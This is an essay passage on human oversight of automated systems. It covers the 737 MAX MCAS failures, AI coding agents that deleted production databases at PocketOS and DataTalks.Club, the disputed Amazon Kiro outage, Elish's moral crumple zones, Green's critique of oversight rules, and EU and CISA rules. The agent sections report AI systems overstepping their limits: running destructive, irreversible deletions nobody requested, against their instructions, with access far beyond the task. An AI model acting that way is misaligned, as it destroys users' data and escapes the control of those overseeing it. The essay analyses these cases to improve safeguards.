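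The pilots of the Ethiopian aircraft had more information, because US regulators had issued emergency instructions after the first accident. They also cut off the electric power to the stabiliser. But they were flying very fast, with the engines near take-off thrust, and could not turn the backup wheel by hand. They appear to have restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by managing the aircraft's speed and following existing procedures. Both findings can be true, because a crew can make a mistake that would have had less severe consequences in a better-designed aircraft.

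When US regulators allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, they required changes that covered all four needs:

| Need | Before the accidents | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Manuals left out MCAS, and the sensor warning did not work on most aircraft | Manuals describe MCAS, and the warning works on every aircraft |
| Authority | Pilots could cut the power, but might then be unable to turn the wheel | Pilots can always counter MCAS with the control column alone |
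| Competence | No simulator training for an MCAS failure | Simulator training before pilots fly the MAX |
| Time | MCAS could act again after five seconds | MCAS acts only once per event, and not at all if the sensors disagree |

Comparing two sensors does the most to prevent a repeat, because it stops the fault before pilots have to respond. Boeing could have included this comparison from the start.

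### An agent that deleted a company's database

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes management software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly requested them.

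The best account of the permissions comes from Railway, which hosted the database. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent was working on something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing it. The access it used covered everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required. Railway offered narrower levels of access, but the set-up process didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

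Nobody had to approve the deletion either. On Railway's website, a customer who deleted a database had 48 hours to change their mind. The route the agent used had no such delay, and the backups also appeared to be gone. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, but the OECD's entry lists significant data loss. The accounts may differ because the entry's summary is AI-generated or because they describe different points in time.

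The people at PocketOS had the authority to stop their agent, and there is no reason to doubt they would have recognised a disastrous command. But they had only nine seconds to notice and stop it, and apparently did not know how much the agent could do. Their written instruction stated what they wanted but did not enforce it, much like the account limit at Knight Capital, which nobody had connected to the system that sent the orders.

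Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to every route and to the backups. This is a good remedy because it gives people 48 hours to respond instead of nine seconds, and it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Railway also promotes its own connection for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of actions, and claims that an agent can't go rogue when using it. That claim is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted action on the wrong thing.

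Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, describes a similar loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, after an AI agent ran a command that wiped his production systems. Interviewed in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he takes responsibility and argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. His reasoning suits his case because he teaches the software involved and had set up the infrastructure himself, so he could have supplied whatever was missing.

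### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility is harder to assign when one person supervises a system that others designed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

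One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it was shut. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Many people remember the accident as human error, although the operators had acted on what the plant's designers chose to show them.

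Elish argues that control is now spread across designers, managers, software and operators, while people still look for one individual who made the mistake. The operator is also the easiest to find, because records show who was on duty but rarely who decided, years earlier, what an indicator light would mean.

A recent dispute at Amazon, which looks similar at first, concerns a 13-hour disruption to a service of its cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* summarises a Financial Times report in which anonymous employees attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant. They said Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Its changes normally needed approval from two people, but this time the engineer using it had broader permissions.

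Amazon disputes that Kiro was the cause. It told The Stack (*AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*) that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the broad permissions were "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the disruption affected one service in one of two regions in mainland China. In its own statement, Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second event entirely false.

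If the engineer gave themselves those permissions, they deserve part of the blame. If the company assigned the permissions, the word "user" is misleading, because the engineer had more access than anyone expected and perhaps didn't know it. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that it saw an organisational problem too.

The 737 MAX shows that operators don't always absorb the blame when a system fails. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive said that pilots had not completely followed the procedures in some cases. But investigators soon turned to the design and the information pilots lacked. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the regulators who decided on pilot training. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.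 No court held any person responsible for the decision to rely on a single sensor.

Elish's idea can also excuse too much. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react had she been watching the road. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for a criminal case against Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had the authority to brake and probably the time, so she was more than a crumple zone. But Uber knew, or should have known, that people can't watch a reliable machine for hours without help.

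### Green's objection to oversight rules

One response to all these cases is to require better human oversight by law. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on how public agencies use algorithms, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies allow agencies to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
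2. Research suggests that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors.
3. The oversight therefore fails to protect anyone, but it makes the algorithm look acceptable.
4. Agencies and vendors can then use flawed algorithms and point to the person when something goes wrong.

The argument also applies to industry. Suppose a steelworks buys software that produces two bad setpoints a shift, too many to let it run by itself. The company adds an approval step, and the operator catches one bad setpoint in five. On average, 1.6 bad setpoints still reach the furnace each shift. The managers might have rejected the software without the approval step, but now they can tell the board that a person approves every setpoint.

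Research on automation bias supports Green's second step, but the step is too strong as a general rule. In 2019, for example, operators at the Toledo refinery stopped the overflow in time. A factory can also usually inspect the product to find out whether a decision was right, whereas an agency that decides whether to release a prisoner may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

Rules can best answer Green by requiring evidence that oversight is effective, rather than just requiring a person to be present. Process safety engineers have worked this way for years. They usually credit an alarm and an operator together with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. If a hazard requires a factor of 1,000, the operator's contribution still counts, but adding an operator can't make an otherwise inadequate design look safe enough.

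Green would probably accept much of this. He wants agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to let the public review the decision. His objection therefore applies only to weak rules. It remains a serious problem for industry because most AI systems that recommend setpoints or orders aren't part of any formal risk analysis, so nobody limits what their owners can claim that human approval achieves.

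### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system and its risks, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
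- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together the two articles cover information, authority and competence well, but neither sets a minimum time. A regulator might decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that does its damage in nine seconds, but the text includes no calculation like the one for process safety time. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is also weak protection, since a warning was not enough in the capsule experiment.

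These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before the deadline. The reasons it gives are delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. There are now two dates:

| High-risk AI systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as certain uses in critical infrastructure and employment | 2 December 2027 |
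| Those in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, Section A, such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |

As Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out, not every AI system in the Annex III sectors is high-risk. For critical infrastructure, the annex covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not list steelworks. An AI system that shuts a gas valve when the pressure becomes dangerous would probably count as a safety component.

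The Omnibus also changes the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that solely optimise performance or provide automation have no safety function, and neither do those that check quality for reasons unrelated to safety. However, the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A fuel-saving system could therefore be a safety component if its failure might cause an explosion.

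Another provision, which may matter more than the dates, applies the duties to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. Once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same. A control system for a water network that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be sold new in 2032 without complying with Article 14. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

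Article 14 would not have covered either of the cases above. The Act regulates AI, and MCAS was a fixed rule. The PocketOS agent was AI, but writing software for a rental platform is not on the list of high-risk uses. Article 14 probably would not cover the furnace software either. Article 4, on AI literacy, does apply to nearly all companies that use AI. The Omnibus weakened it, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

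### Machinery

Many factory systems come under a different law, the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. (Older texts give 14 January, but a correction moved several of the regulation's dates by six days, according to a list by the consultancy IBF Solutions.) The regulation covers new machines whether or not they contain AI so, unlike the AI Act, which would not cover MCAS, it applies even when a machine follows a simple rule that relies on one bad sensor.

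The regulation's most detailed provisions on supervision concern autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless vehicles in a warehouse. If such a machine needs a supervisor, that person must get a complete and accurate view of where it is and what it is doing, along with warnings of present or impending danger. They must also be able to stop it from a distance or send it to a safe position. The machine must not operate unless the supervision function is active. These provisions deal with information and authority better than Article 14, because they specify what the supervisor must see. But the regulation doesn't set a minimum time between the warning and the danger, so a warning could still come too late.

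The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply. Article 14 would otherwise have covered high-risk AI in machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission has to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14 and the Act's other design rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* concludes that the protection still exists but has moved.

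That seems right for the design of machines but less certain for the workplace. The provisions the Commission must carry over include quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but not Article 26, which requires the company using the system to choose overseers with competence and authority. Other European laws require employers to train workers on their equipment, but training doesn't give an operator the right to stop a production line. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* is more cautious and notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

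A manufacturer could, for example, sell a robot with an excellent stop function to a factory whose managers discipline any worker who stops it. The manufacturer would have met its duties, but the worker would have control in name only.

### Guidance for plants

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and its partner agencies directly addresses AI in industrial control, but it is voluntary. It recommends that owners understand AI, educate their staff about its risks, consider whether a given use is worthwhile, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. It identifies two risks relevant to the four needs. Models of a process can drift over time, so an operator's information gets worse without any visible fault. AI can also lead people to bypass safety processes, which would leave the operator in charge of a plant whose limits no longer hold.

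This guidance deals with the limits of human reaction time better than the human oversight rules in the two EU laws do, because its failsafes return a system to a safe state without anyone having to react. But the guidance is written for critical infrastructure, and regulators won't fine a steelworks that ignores it.

| | Information | Authority | Competence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Required, in the design and at work | Required | No minimum |
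| Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machines | Required in detail | Power to stop the machine or make it safe | Mostly left to instructions and other laws | Warning of danger, no minimum |
| CISA and partners | Recommended | Human approval recommended | Staff education recommended | Failsafes recommended |

A plant could use a method from process safety to fill the gap in the last column. For each AI system, it could name the person who answers for it, measure in a drill how long that person takes to stop the system after a fault, and compare that time with the process safety time. If the person is too slow, the managers have to change the system or answer for it themselves.
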